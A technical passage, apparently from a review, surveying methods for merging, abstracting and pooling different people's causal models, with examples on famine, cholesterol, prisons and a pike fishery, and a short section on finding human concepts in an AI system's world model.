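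To put this in symbols, let Par₂(C) be the direct causes of C in M₂, and let X be the shared variables other than C. Let Cᵢ(x, u) be the value of C in model Mᵢ under do(X = x) when the outside factors have the values u. The conditions are then:

1. Par₂(C) = {B in M₂ : M₁ has a path from B to C with no other variable of M₂ in between}
2. Every path in M₁ from an outside factor to C contains a member of Par₂(C).
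3. C₁(x, u₁) = C₂(x, u₂) for all x, u₁ and u₂

Nadia's model dominates Tom's on famine. Rainfall is the only direct cause of famine in Tom's model, and in Nadia's it leads to famine through the harvest. Rainfall is also Nadia's only outside factor, so every path to famine starts with it. In both models, good rain prevents famine and poor rain causes it. Tom's model doesn't dominate Nadia's, because the harvest is the direct cause of famine in her model, and his has no harvest variable.

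The merged model takes each shared variable's equation from the model that dominates on that variable. Every other variable keeps the equation from the only model that includes it. Here the result is Y = R, F = 1 − Y and G = F. With the merged model, we can work out whether people would leave if irrigation guaranteed the harvest, which we couldn't do with Nadia's or Tom's model alone. There would be no famine, so nobody would leave.

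### Causes that only one person includes

Suppose Nadia learns that locusts (L) can also destroy the harvest. She treats them as a second outside factor and changes her equation to Y = R × (1 − L), so that the harvest is good only if it rains and there are no locusts. The first condition still holds, but the second fails, because the path L→Y→F doesn't go through rainfall. The third fails too, because in a wet year with locusts, Nadia expects a famine and Tom doesn't.

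Alrajeh and colleagues fix this with a default setting, which gives a normal value to each outside factor that only one of the models includes. They keep the first condition and replace the other two with a weaker version of the third. The models now have to agree about C only when those factors have their default values and any outside factors they share have the same values in both. If the default is no locusts, Nadia's equations again give F = 1 − R, and her model dominates Tom's. The merged model uses her new equation for the harvest. Tom's belief that good rain prevents famine still holds in it, but only in years without locusts.

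The reasoning is that Tom may have left locusts out because they never came to the place where he worked. But he may have considered them and concluded that they do no harm. The default setting treats both cases the same way, so it hides a disagreement in the second.

Alrajeh and colleagues introduce default settings with an example from the criminologists Sampson, Winship and Knight. In the first expert's model, arrest policy affects both the amount of domestic violence and whether offenders expect their partners to report it. Violence affects how often victims call the police, and those calls affect the chance of an arrest. In the second expert's model, violence affects arrests directly, and arrests affect later violence through formal and informal sanctions. The first model dominates on both violence and arrests, since it adds a cause of violence and puts victims' calls between violence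 and arrests. But the second expert might not be able to explain a change in violence caused by a new arrest policy, so the models may be compatible only relative to a default.

Sampson, Winship and Knight had already merged the two models informally and got the same graph that this method produces. This is some evidence that the method matches what researchers already do. However, the experts provided only arrows, some marked positive or negative, so Alrajeh and colleagues had to assume that the underlying equations agreed.

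### Why the famine experts fail the test

Experts 1 and 2 from the famine example cannot merge their models. (Alrajeh and colleagues number them the other way round.) Expert 1 thinks that yield and conflict both affect famine directly, while expert 2 thinks that only yield does. For expert 1's model to dominate on famine, yield would have to be the only variable with an uninterrupted path to famine in expert 1's graph, but conflict has one too. For expert 2's model to dominate, conflict would need a path to famine that avoids yield in expert 2's graph, but its only path goes through yield. Likewise, neither model dominates on yield, which conflict affects according to expert 2 but not expert 1.

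Expert 1 could merge with someone who accepts the same graph and adds that government corruption leads to conflict, as long as their equations agree. The merged model would be the second person's, which includes corruption.

The first condition allows a longer route only if it goes through variables that the other model lacks. Two models with exactly the same variables have no such routes, so two people can merge them only if the models are already identical, with the same direct causes and the same equation for every variable.

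Merging also has limited use when experts agree on an effect but not on how it happens. An expert who draws conflict as a direct cause of famine (P→F) can merge with one who thinks that conflict causes famine by closing roads, if their equations agree. But if one expert's model has only the route through roads and another's has only the route through ruined fields, each model includes a direct cause of famine that the other leaves out. Neither model then dominates, so the two can't be merged.

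### What merging preserves

Alrajeh and colleagues' Theorem 4.8 gives several guarantees for compatible models:

- The merged graph has no loops.
- If two variables appear in one person's model, the first influences the second in the merged model exactly when it does in that person's. Influence here can be direct or indirect.
- Every conclusion about the variables in one person's model, including what would happen if someone intervened on them, stays true in the merged model. Outside factors that only one model includes must have their default values.
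- The order of merging makes no difference. With three or more models, each must also be compatible with the merger of the others.

The first guarantee follows from the second. Suppose the merged graph had a loop, and take any arrow A→B in that loop. The equation for B came from one person's model, so that model contains both A and B. In the merged graph, A influences B, and B influences A through the rest of the loop. By the second guarantee, both are true in that person's model, so it would also contain a loop. This is impossible because none of the original graphs has a loop.

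Alrajeh and colleagues say that their method satisfies every requirement in the impossibility theorem for voting on arrows except neutrality, the part of unbiasedness that requires a rule to treat accepting and rejecting an arrow alike. They think it is reasonable to accept an arrow between two shared variables only if both models have it, which favours rejection.

However, Alrajeh and colleagues avoid the theorem by restricting the inputs, not by rejecting neutrality. Bradley and colleagues assume that everyone uses the same variables and that a rule must return a graph for every profile. Alrajeh and colleagues say that their method accepts all possible inputs, but it returns a merged model only for compatible ones, and models with the same variables are compatible only if they are identical. Any sensible rule would return the right graph for people who already agree on every arrow, whether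 or not it favours rejection. The method is useful mainly when people's models contain different variables, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

### Merging part of a model

Models can also fail the test because people list different causes for the same variable. Alrajeh and colleagues build two models from Useem and Clayton's research on radicalisation in American prisons, one for a prison in Pennsylvania and one for the Texas prison system. In both, radicalisation depends on order in the prison, the boundary between the prison and radicalising communities, and missionary leadership among the inmates. But in the Pennsylvania model, the causes of disorder are corruption, lax management and prisoners who could roam freely. In the Texas model, they are rapid growth in the number of inmates, inmates who helped the authorities keep order, and inmates' sense of deprivation, so neither model dominates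 the other on order.

Alrajeh and colleagues sketched a solution in 2018 and worked it out in the 2020 version. Two models are partially compatible if they pass a weaker test, which ignores any direct cause that appears in only one of them. In the merged model, order in the prison has all six causes, but its equation is incomplete. Nobody has said how much disorder corrupt guards would cause in a prison that was also growing rapidly, so the merged model leaves this open. A claim is true in the merged model only if it would be true however we filled the gaps.

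Alrajeh and colleagues say that the guarantees of Theorem 4.8 carry over to partial merging, and omit the proof because it is almost identical. One part seems wrong as printed. It says that if two models each dominate the other on a variable under the weaker test, they have the same direct causes for that variable. But the two prison models dominate each other on disorder even though they share none of its causes, because the test has nothing left to compare. The group therefore needs a rule for combining the two equations, such as using each model's equation whenever the causes found only in the other model have their default values.

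Another approach is to divide each model into smaller ones and merge those that are compatible. It must be possible to order the parts so that no variable in a later part influences a variable in an earlier one. Any variables a part uses from other parts become outside factors in that part. Every model can be divided into parts with one variable each, but that is useless in practice, so the challenge is to find parts worth studying separately.

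In the prison example, the parts about the boundary with outside communities are fully compatible. The more detailed Pennsylvania part also covers whether prisoners may wear street clothes and whether religious leaders may hold services freely. Alrajeh and colleagues conclude that changing either of these could affect the boundary in both models. If radicalisation requires all three factors, a secure boundary would be enough to prevent it, and the prisons would not need to settle what causes disorder.

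This conclusion depends on Alrajeh and colleagues' assumption that people who use the same variable are referring to the same phenomenon in the same domain. That assumption is questionable here because the two models describe different prisons. A rule about clothing might help in Pennsylvania and have no effect in Texas, and the Texas model doesn't include clothing.

Their other cases are two child deaths in Britain. Peter Connelly, known as Baby P, died in 2007 after months of abuse, and an inquiry separately examined each profession and organisation involved. Each expert knew about one area, such as the police, the courts, the medical system or social services. Alrajeh and colleagues divided a simplified model of the case along similar lines, but they had to split social services into two parts, because a single part would have come both before and after the court. A visit from social workers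 could affect whether there was a court hearing, and the hearing could affect whether the child went on the child protection register.

In the case of Victoria Climbié, who died of hypothermia while living with her great-aunt, the researchers expect to reuse the parts for the police, the medical system, the family and the courts. They would add one for the church, whose pastors had been worried about her but hadn't contacted child protection services. A part that appears in several cases suggests where a reform might do the most good. But the researchers don't give the full Climbié model, and neither case shows how to resolve a disagreement, because the experts on Baby P covered separate subjects. The cases are better evidence that the method can help divide the work of building a large model.

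Smaller parts also make the calculations easier. If a computer has a complete table for every equation, the time it needs to check compatibility grows moderately with the size of the tables, but the tables become huge when variables have many causes. If the equations are short formulas instead, the check is co-NP-hard, so, like the search for the best fused graph, it may be very slow for large models. Suppose that C always equals 1 in one model, but in another it equals 1 only when a complicated logical formula is true. The models can agree about C only if the formula is true for every combination of its variables' values, and no known method can check that quickly for all formulas. Checking partial compatibility is just as hard.

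### Experts who considered different causes

A missing arrow between two variables can mean that someone looked for an effect and found none, or that they never looked. Alrajeh and colleagues' method cannot distinguish these cases if both variables are in the model. Friedenberg and Halpern (2018), in *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas*, therefore have every expert also list the possible causes they considered for each variable, including those they rejected.

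Suppose two experts disagree about a variable C. The first expert's model can explain the second's if three conditions hold. Both models must allow the same values for C. The first expert must have considered every cause of C that the second considered. And if setting the causes the second considered can give C some value in the second model, the same settings must give C that value in the first model under some choice of outside factors. Compatibility now requires that, for every shared variable, one of the models can explain the other. The merged model uses the explaining model's equation for that variable.

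In Friedenberg and Halpern's example, two scientists study a chemical reaction that needs reactants A and B. The mechanism expert knows that the reaction occurs if A + B is at least 9 at freezing temperatures, 5 at cool temperatures and 4 at hot ones, but assumes that the amount of B always equals the supply of an ingredient, B′. The production expert knows how B forms, and has found that freezing temperatures add 2 to the amount of B. This expert never considered whether temperature affects the reaction itself, and thinks that it occurs whenever A + B is at least 5.

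Under Alrajeh and colleagues' test, the models are incompatible because both include temperature but give it different effects, but Friedenberg and Halpern's method can merge them. The mechanism expert can explain the production expert's rule for the reaction by supposing that the temperature was cool. The production expert can explain why B seemed to equal B′ by supposing that it wasn't freezing. The merged model therefore takes its equation for B from the production expert and its equation for the reaction from the mechanism expert. The table shows what each model predicts at freezing temperatures if somebody sets A to 4.

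| Supply of B′ | Mechanism expert | Production expert | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A + B = 6, no reaction | A + B = 8, reaction | A + B = 8, no reaction |
| 3 | A + B = 7, no reaction | A + B = 9, reaction | A + B = 9, reaction |

If the merged model is right, each expert alone gets one of the two cases wrong.

The same idea could reconcile famine experts 1 and 2, depending on which effects they considered. Suppose expert 1 thinks that either a failed harvest or conflict causes famine, but never considered whether conflict affects the harvest. Expert 2 thinks that conflict ruins the harvest and that famine occurs exactly when the harvest fails, but never considered whether conflict affects famine directly. Each can explain the other's equation by supposing that the other was thinking of peaceful years. The merged model has both P→Y and P→F, which is expert 3's graph. But if expert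 2 considered a direct effect and rejected it, the merger fails. In a year with conflict and a good harvest, expert 1 expects famine and expert 2 doesn't, and no outside factor can change either prediction. Expert 2 probably did reject a direct effect in the original example, since there expert 2 thinks that conflict contributes to famine only by disrupting farming.

The more generous test loses some of the guarantees of Theorem 4.8. For example, suppose one expert thinks that A affects B and that C affects D, while another thinks that B affects C and that D affects A. If neither considered the other's arrows, their models can pass the test, but the merged model has the loop A→B→C→D→A. Friedenberg and Halpern suggest a quick check, which is to put both experts' arrows in one graph. If that graph has no loop, the merged model has none either.

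A merged model may also fail to explain something that one of the experts observed. Suppose one expert thinks C occurs when exactly one of A and B does. The other thinks D causes both A and B, and has seen C occur without considering why. In the merged model, A and B always occur together, so C never occurs. Friedenberg and Halpern treat such models as incompatible and say the experts need to do more experiments. They prove that if the merged model can explain both originals, it is the simplest model that can.

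A bigger concern is that an explanation can be too easy to find. In another of their examples, one expert thinks that C is the sum of three quantities, each between 0 and 10. Another has considered those quantities and thinks that C depends only on a fourth variable, D, which can take any value from 0 to 30. The second expert can therefore explain any sum by saying that D happened to equal it. As a result, the test keeps the second expert's equation, and the merged model loses the first expert's belief that raising any of the three quantities would raise C. Merging under Alrajeh and colleagues' conditions would never discard a conclusion like this.

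Friedenberg and Halpern respond by counting how many different settings of the outside factors an explanation needs. The famine experts need only one, a year without conflict. The explanation with D needs a different value for each of the 31 possible sums (Friedenberg and Halpern count 30). Whoever is combining the models chooses a limit on the number of settings, and can refuse to merge models that exceed it or give them less weight. Friedenberg and Halpern expect their test to be manageable for models with few variables, though it is probably harder to compute than Alrajeh and colleagues'.

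### How much the experts have to agree on

Both methods need equations, and experts often provide only arrows. Alrajeh and colleagues' method also requires the equations to agree exactly. If two agronomists have the same graph but one thinks an extra centimetre of rain adds 50 kilograms to a field's yield and the other thinks it adds 52, their models are incompatible. Averaging the two estimates would serve them better than refusing to merge the models.

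Alrajeh and colleagues assume that each expert is certain of a single model. They suggest representing an uncertain expert as several experts, one for each model the person considers possible. They also assign probabilities to the different merged models that compatible subsets of experts would produce. But merging two models' equations does not determine how likely the outside factors are. Nadia and Tom can agree on every equation and still disagree about how often it rains, so they would have to pool those probabilities separately.

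Compatible models must also allow the same values for each shared variable. A model with rainfall in millimetres cannot be merged with one that has it only as good or poor, even if the beliefs behind them are consistent. The comparison also assumes that a shared name refers to the same thing, so two models can pass every test even when the people who built them mean different things by "famine".

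## When people divide the world into different variables

Voting, pooling and merging equations all require variables that mean the same thing to everyone, but people often don't share such variables. For example, one doctor reasons about total cholesterol while another reasons about two kinds of cholesterol. Similarly, one ecologist counts all deer together while another counts red deer and fallow deer separately.

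Sometimes two people's variables differ only in how they label the same states. In *Causal Models with Constraints* (2023), one person's model has temperature in Celsius, another's has it in Fahrenheit, and the equation TF = 1.8TC + 32 links them. Every state in one model has exactly one counterpart in the other, so translating between them loses no information. Combining models is harder when one person's variable groups together states that another person treats as separate.

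### Two routes to one prediction

A coarse causal model is an abstraction of a finer one if, after translation, the two agree about the effects of interventions. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, made this exact with two maps. The map τ takes each state of the fine model to a state of the coarse one. The map ω takes each intervention that the fine model allows to an intervention on the coarse one, with "do nothing" counted as an intervention. The coarse model is an exact transformation of the fine one if, for every allowed intervention i,

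τ(Pr_fine under i) = Pr_coarse under ω(i)

On the left, we intervene in the fine model and then translate the result by giving each coarse state the total probability of the fine states that τ maps to it. On the right, we translate the intervention first and then perform it in the coarse model. Both sides must give the same probabilities.

Rubenstein and colleagues also require ω to cover every intervention that the coarse model allows and to preserve order, meaning that if one fine intervention adds further settings to another, the same must hold of their translations. Without these requirements, absurd translations could be accepted. For example, if two quantities always sum to zero when nobody intervenes, a coarse model could treat leaving everything alone as setting the sum to zero and still get all the probabilities right.

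Averages sometimes pass the test. Suppose two irrigation channels water three fields. A litre from the first channel adds 3, 2 and 1 kilograms to the three fields' yields, and a litre from the second adds 0, 1 and 5. Either way, a litre adds 6 kilograms in total, so the average yield depends only on the average amount of water. Rubenstein and colleagues prove this for any number of causes and effects, as long as the effects are linear, every cause has the same total effect a, and interventions set all the causes or all the effects at once. With n causes and m effects, the average effect rises by an/m for each unit of the average cause, which here is 6 × 2/3 = 4. (They print a/m. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, give the correct figure.)

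Beckers and Halpern think exact transformations are too easy to find. A convenient choice of ω, or of probabilities for the outside factors, can hide real differences between two models. In their stricter definitions, τ alone determines ω. As *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions* (2024) restates the rule, a fine intervention corresponds to a coarse one only if τ maps the states it leaves possible onto exactly those the coarse one leaves possible.

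Beckers and Halpern give an example with 99 voters and a campaign that can run either, both or neither of two advertisements. The coarse model replaces the individual votes with the totals for three groups. Voters within a group all respond to the advertisements in the same way. This model works if the advertisements are the only things anyone can change. If someone can also fix the third voter's vote, the coarse model has no matching intervention, because fixing one vote doesn't fix the group's total. Beckers and Halpern expect the definition they call constructive abstraction to be the most useful. It gives each coarse variable its own cluster of fine variables, just as each total in this example has its own group of votes.

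### Total cholesterol

Doctors once thought that total cholesterol was an important cause of heart disease, but experiments with different diets gave conflicting results. The results conflicted because total cholesterol includes both LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL, which lowers it. Rubenstein and colleagues give this explanation, using an example that Spirtes and Scheines used in 2004.

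Suppose Ruth's model has only total cholesterol and heart disease, while Sam's has LDL and HDL as separate causes. Using invented numbers, suppose the risk of heart disease in Sam's model is 5%, plus 0.1 percentage points for each unit of LDL, minus 0.1 percentage points for each unit of HDL.

| | LDL | HDL | Total | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any diet | 120 | 50 | 170 | 12% |
| Diet that raises LDL | 150 | 50 | 200 | 15% |
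| Diet that raises HDL | 120 | 80 | 200 | 9% |

Both diets set Ruth's variable to 200, but one raises the risk and the other lowers it. No single prediction for "total cholesterol is set to 200" can match both rows, so Ruth's model is not an abstraction of Sam's. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2026) measures this kind of failure by the largest gap between the two routes. If Ruth predicts 12%, she is wrong by three percentage points for each diet, and any other prediction makes one of the errors larger.

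Ruth's model would be an abstraction if LDL and HDL had the same effect, which is the condition on averages again, or if the mixture never changed. If HDL made up a quarter of the total in every patient and under every available diet, the risk would be 5% plus 0.05 points for each unit of total cholesterol, and Ruth would predict as well as Sam. If a company then developed a drug that raises only HDL, Ruth's model would stop being an abstraction, although nothing about how cholesterol works would have changed. Whether a variable is too coarse therefore depends on what people can do, and two people who can do different things may both have good reasons for the variables they use.

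Putting all the variables into one model doesn't answer Ruth's question either. *Causal Models with Constraints* considers a model with total cholesterol, its components and the constraint that the components add up to the total. If we set the total to 200 for Sam's patient, we contradict the constraint unless we disconnect the usual equation for at least one component. Disconnecting the equation for LDL raises LDL to 150, and disconnecting the one for HDL raises HDL to 80. These results match the two diets in the table, so somebody still has to choose between them.

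Reversing the arrow may not help. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) works through a version in which total cholesterol and heart disease are correlated, and argues that neither direction gives a valid causal model of the two. Ruth could use the correlation to predict who will fall ill, but she would have no graph she could use to decide what to do about it.

### Two sound models with almost nothing in common

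Ruth's model was wrong about diets, but two people can also have sound models of the same system that have almost nothing in common. Suppose a chamber for growing plants has four programmes. Mould grows whenever the air is wet, and seeds sprout whenever it is hot.

| Programme | Air | Temperature | Mould? | Seeds sprout? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wet | Cold | Yes | No |
| 2 | Wet | Hot | Yes | Yes |
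| 3 | Dry | Hot | No | Yes |
| 4 | Dry | Cold | No | No |

Ines cares about mould and distinguishes only wet programmes from dry ones, so she groups them as {1,2} and {3,4}. Jonas cares about sprouting and groups them by heat, as {2,3} and {4,1}. Both models pass the test for abstraction because every programme that Ines calls wet produces mould, and every programme that Jonas calls hot makes seeds sprout.

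A common coarsening is a grouping that both Ines and Jonas can express. Ines can't separate 1 from 2, Jonas can't separate 2 from 3, and Ines can't separate 3 from 4. All four programmes must therefore go into a single cell, so the only thing both can say about the chamber is that some programme is running. Their common refinement, the coarsest grouping that makes all the distinctions either of them makes, has the four cells {1}, {2}, {3} and {4}. This is the full fine model, which neither of them has.

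The same problem also arises with probabilities. Kostka and Chudziak (2026), in *Explainable Belief Harmonization under Dynamic Epistemic Partitions*, study agents that must give equal probabilities to states they can't tell apart. When an agent's grouping changes, they average its probabilities within each new cell, and they prove that no other permitted change keeps each cell's total. We can use the same rule to restate Ines's beliefs for Jonas. If she is 80% sure that the programme is wet, she gives programmes 1 and 2 a probability of 0.4 each, and 3 and 4 a probability of 0.1 each. Averaging within {2,3} gives 0.25 each, and so does averaging within {4,1}, which erases everything Ines believed about the programme. The only probabilities that both could hold are 0.25 for every programme.

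Kostka and Chudziak's main example is much easier. A laser sensor sorts six kinds of road surface into three groups, and a camera sorts them into two by merging two of the laser's groups. The laser can therefore distinguish everything that the camera can. Total cholesterol and its components are nested in the same way, but wet and hot are not.

The number of cells in the common refinement also doubles with each further person whose yes-or-no distinction cuts across all the others, so 20 such people would need 2²⁰ cells, or about a million. The shared model also needs observations of what happens in the combined cells. Suppose the plants rot only under programme 2. Ines would see rot under some wet programmes and Jonas under some hot ones, and neither could predict it. Joining their models gives no information about rot unless somebody tests wet and hot together.

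### Whether partial models fit into a joint one

People who each know part of a system may hope that a single model contains all the parts. Statisticians call the probabilistic version of this the marginal problem, which is to find probabilities over all the variables together, given probabilities for overlapping sets of them.

There may be no shared model that fits everyone's findings. Suppose there are three switches, each with two positions. Three people each study a different pair, and each finds that the two switches in their pair are always in opposite positions. Each finding is possible by itself, but all three can't be true, because at least two of the switches must be in the same position.

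More often there are too many answers. Suppose one person knows that half of all years are wet, and that the harvest is good in 90% of wet years and 10% of dry ones. Another knows that famine follows 10% of good harvests and 50% of bad ones. The probability of famine in a wet year could then be anything from 0 to 20%.

Causal knowledge can narrow the range. *Merging joint distributions via causal model classes with low VC dimension* (2018) gives the example of two cause-effect pairs that join into a chain. If rainfall affects the harvest, the harvest affects famine, and there is no hidden common cause, then once we know the harvest, knowing the rainfall doesn't help us predict famine any better. The probability of famine in a wet year must then be 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 50% = 14%. The paper suggests that the causal problem may have a unique solution where the statistical one doesn't, but only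 under an assumption that rules out coincidences.

A joint model can also settle questions that a partial one leaves open. *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (2022) considers two models with known graphs, X→Z and Y→Z, when nobody has observed X, Y and Z together. Requiring the two models to fit into one joint model rules out some models that the separate data allow. For example, suppose half of patients recover with a drug and half recover without it. The drug might do nothing, or it might save half of the patients and harm the other half. A second study finds that patients with a certain gene always recover and those without it never do. If patients took the drug regardless of whether they had the gene, the drug can't have affected anyone, because the gene alone determines who recovers.

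All these cases need at least one shared variable with the same values in both models. Schooltink and Zennaro drop this requirement. One of their models covers hunting, squirrels, deer and berry bushes. Another covers wolves, eagles, red deer, fallow deer and squirrels. They map both into a coarser model with humans, predators, deer and squirrels, in which "deer" is the sum of red deer and fallow deer. Each detailed model covers only part of the coarse one, which an ordinary abstraction wouldn't allow, so they call the maps embeddings.

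Their Theorem 5 shows that the coarse model is a joint model for all the detailed ones if each embedding gives the same predictions by both routes and every detailed variable has a coarse counterpart. In the example, someone would first have to remove the berry bushes variable. But their definition guarantees only that the graphs agree, not the numbers. "Deer" could have the same problem as total cholesterol if, say, red deer compete with squirrels for food and fallow deer don't.

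Schooltink and Zennaro show that several coarse models may fit even when every embedding is consistent. They conjecture that only one fits if every arrow and every hidden common cause falls within at least one of the detailed models. They also try the method on simulated data, with 2,000 observations from one model and 4,000 from the other. They translated both sets into the coarse variables and combined them to estimate how deer and squirrel numbers vary together. The error was 0.22, compared with 0.34 and 0.77 for the separate sets, where zero is perfect. Neither set records how predators and humans vary together, so to estimate this they had to fill in the missing values with statistical guesses.

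### Passing causal beliefs along a network

One response is to give up on a single joint model. D'Acunto and Battiloro (2025), in *The Relativity of Causal Knowledge*, give each person, sensor or AI agent its own causal model and call the search for a unique "true" causal description ill-posed. They link two agents whose models have a common abstraction. To pass on a belief, the first agent translates it into the abstraction, and the second translates it from there into its own variables. The first translation usually loses detail that the second agent can't recover.

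The information that reaches a person depends on the route it takes. Suppose Asha, Ben and Carla all know the four programmes of the growing chamber. Asha and Ben can talk only about whether it is wet or dry, and Ben and Carla only about whether it is hot or cold. Asha believes that programme 2 is running. Ben learns from her that it is wet, but he can't pass this on to Carla, so she learns nothing. If Asha and Carla could talk directly about temperature, Carla would learn that it is hot.

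D'Acunto and Battiloro define a network as being in agreement when each agent has one probability distribution and any two linked agents' distributions become the same in their shared abstraction. They present this as how a unified description can emerge, but such agreement can be very weak. Suppose Asha believes in programme 2, Ben in programme 1 and Carla in programme 4. Asha and Ben agree that it is wet, and Ben and Carla agree that it is cold, so the whole network agrees by this definition. Yet Asha thinks it is wet and hot, while Carla thinks it is dry and cold.

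The framework also assumes the shared abstractions instead of finding them. The only grouping of the programmes common to Ines and Jonas puts all of them in one group, so a link between their models could not carry any information about which programme is running. A follow-up, *Networks of Causal Abstractions* (2025), does not require complete causal models, known graphs or data from interventions, which would make the approach easier to use on real data.

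D'Acunto and Battiloro's Theorem 1 seems to be wrong. It states that if we average distributions that an agent's causal model can produce under various interventions, the model can produce the average too. They want this so that an agent can blend other agents' views with its own. They allow only interventions that add no arrows, so if drought and conflict are unconnected in a model, they are independent in every distribution it produces. But averaging two such distributions can make them dependent, as it did for the pessimist and the optimist who disagreed about both. The proof fails where it treats an average of products as a product of averages. Blending beliefs depends on this step, though translating them between agents doesn't.

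### Hidden variables that others can recover

*Natural Latents* asks what one person can guarantee about another person's concepts without knowing what they are. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Each hidden variable must account for the whole connection between X₁ and X₂, so that the two are independent once its value is known. The paper calls this condition mediation. It asks when Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's variable is.

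She can be sure exactly when her variable also meets a second condition, redundancy, which means that its value can be worked out from either observable alone. A hidden variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately one. Two well-separated portions give almost the same reading, and once we know the temperature, knowing the details of one portion barely helps us predict the details of the other.

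The two conditions are enough because if X₁ and X₂ each reveal Alice's variable, they share that information. Bob's variable accounts for the whole connection between X₁ and X₂, so everything they share must go through it, and it must therefore determine Alice's variable. Redundancy is necessary because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ itself as his hidden variable. Alice's variable must therefore be a function of each, which is what redundancy requires. If Alice's and Bob's variables are both natural latents, each determines the other.

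The result holds approximately when its conditions hold approximately. In the paper's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each. Unless the coin is close to fair, it is nearly always the same side in both batches. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first batch, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip.

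Natural latents don't always exist. Suppose the harvests in two villages are each good or bad, and match in eight years out of ten. Alice explains this by the weather and Bob by pests. A natural latent would have to be something you could work out from either harvest alone. But all four combinations occur, so anything you can always work out from either harvest must have the same value every year, and a constant can't explain why the harvests tend to match. Alice's concept therefore isn't guaranteed to translate into Bob's. If each village had a thousand fields, its average yield might reveal the weather almost exactly, and an approximate natural latent could exist.

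The theorem also requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about other things. Famine experts 1 and 2 disagree about whether conflict and crop yields are independent, so the theorem doesn't apply to that pair of variables. It also covers only predictions, not the effects of interventions. A variable can meet the mediation condition either as a common cause of X₁ and X₂ or as a link in a causal chain between them, so Alice and Bob could match their variables perfectly and still disagree about whether changing X₁ would change X₂.

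### Locating many people's concepts in one AI model

Suppose a designer has an AI system with a very detailed world model and wants to find many people's concepts in it. The case of Ines and Jonas suggests looking for a model finer than any person's rather than for common ground. If the AI's model separates every pair of states that anybody separates, each person's concepts correspond to groups of the model's states. The designer can then locate "wet" for Ines and "hot" for Jonas even if neither understands the other.

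Even when a concept can be located, it may not play the causal role its owner expects. An AI system with Sam's model can calculate Ruth's total cholesterol by addition. But if she asks it to lower her total cholesterol to protect her heart, it has to decide which component to lower, and her model doesn't help it choose. The designer could at least detect such concepts by comparing the two routes. People's models are rarely exact, so the designer would probably need a looser test, such as the one in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019).

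A concept may also be hard to find because it is spread across the system's variables. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of abstractions whose coarse variables don't correspond to clusters of fine ones, which a designer searching cluster by cluster would miss. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) applies Beckers and Halpern's definitions to neural networks, with the network as the fine model. This lets a designer check whether a network's calculations follow the structure of a person's model, but a network could follow that structure and still be wrong about what causes famine.

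The biggest gap is that these results mostly assume somebody already has a translation. Schooltink and Zennaro leave learning the maps to future work, and D'Acunto and Battiloro say that learning them together with the network's links is even harder. Natural latents help somewhat by showing which concepts any sufficiently complete model must determine, but the designer still has to work out which human words refer to those concepts.

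Training the AI system to translate correctly is also hard because, as Friedl and colleagues point out, a training objective can't depend directly on variables that the developers can't observe. In their example, a person and an AI system receive the same camera and laser data from a drone. The system may have a much better idea of the shapes and distances of nearby objects, but the developers can reward it based only on what they can observe. If "famine" means that people aren't eating, and the developers see only grain prices and official reports, they can't directly reward the system for tracking famine instead of the reports.

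## What happened when real groups' causal maps were pooled

Some researchers have collected people's causal models, combined them and checked the result. They could check whether the combined model is accurate, whether the contributors recognise it as their own view, and whether it helps them make better decisions. A model can pass one of these tests and fail the others. For example, a combined model of a fishery could be accurate even if no angler believes it.

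### Anglers' maps of a pike fishery

Aminpour, Gray and colleagues (2020), in *Wisdom of Stakeholder Crowds in Complex Social-ecological Systems*, pooled the views of 218 people who fish for pike or manage pike waters in north-western Germany. Each person drew a fuzzy cognitive map, a diagram whose arrows carry numbers from −1 to +1 for the sign and strength of each effect. Unlike a causal graph, it may contain loops. A computer runs the map by repeatedly updating each concept's value from those of the concepts that affect it, until the values settle.

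The participants were 135 anglers, 52 managers of angling clubs and 31 fisheries managers. Each drew a map individually, starting from the same list of concepts, which included spawning grounds, angling pressure and cormorants. Seventeen fisheries scientists also drew maps, and the average of their maps served as the standard of comparison.

Aminpour Mohammadabadi (2020), in *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of Stakeholders to Understand Social-Ecological Systems*, a dissertation that reprints the study, gives the formula for running a map:

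new value of concept i = f(cᵢ + Σⱼ cⱼ × Aⱼᵢ)

Here cᵢ is the concept's current value, Aⱼᵢ is the strength of the arrow from concept j, and f squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. To simulate a policy, the researchers held one or more concepts at a fixed value, which works like an intervention because those concepts stop responding to the arrows into them. The values don't measure anything directly. A concept without any arrows settles at about 0.66, whether it stands for algae or cormorants. *Participatory Development and Analysis of a Fuzzy Cognitive Map*, a study of the economy of England's Humber region, also notes that such values are meaningful only in relative terms.

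The researchers compared two ways of pooling. In one-step pooling, they averaged each arrow's strength over everyone who drew it. In two-step pooling, they did this separately for anglers, club managers and fisheries managers, then combined the three resulting maps, preferably by taking each arrow's median strength.

They scored each pooled map on two errors. The structure error compares the two maps' eigenvalues, numbers that summarise a network's overall shape. The prediction error is the average gap between the maps' outputs in 10,000 random scenarios. They divided each error by the largest error of its kind among the maps compared, averaged the two results, and subtracted that average from 1 to get the score.

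| Method of pooling | Structure error | Prediction error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.337 | 0.940 | 0.36 |
| Two steps, average of the three groups | 0.164 | 0.721 | 0.56 |
| Two steps, average weighted towards the smaller groups | 0.124 | 0.687 | 0.59 |
| Two steps, geometric average | 0.093 | 0.667 | 0.62 |
| Two steps, median | 0.084 | 0.623 | 0.65 |

Two-step pooling with the median reduced the structure error by three quarters but the prediction error by only a third. The structure error is also less informative than the prediction error. Swapping only the labels "cormorant" and "algae" on a map wouldn't change the structure error, because the map's eigenvalues would stay the same.

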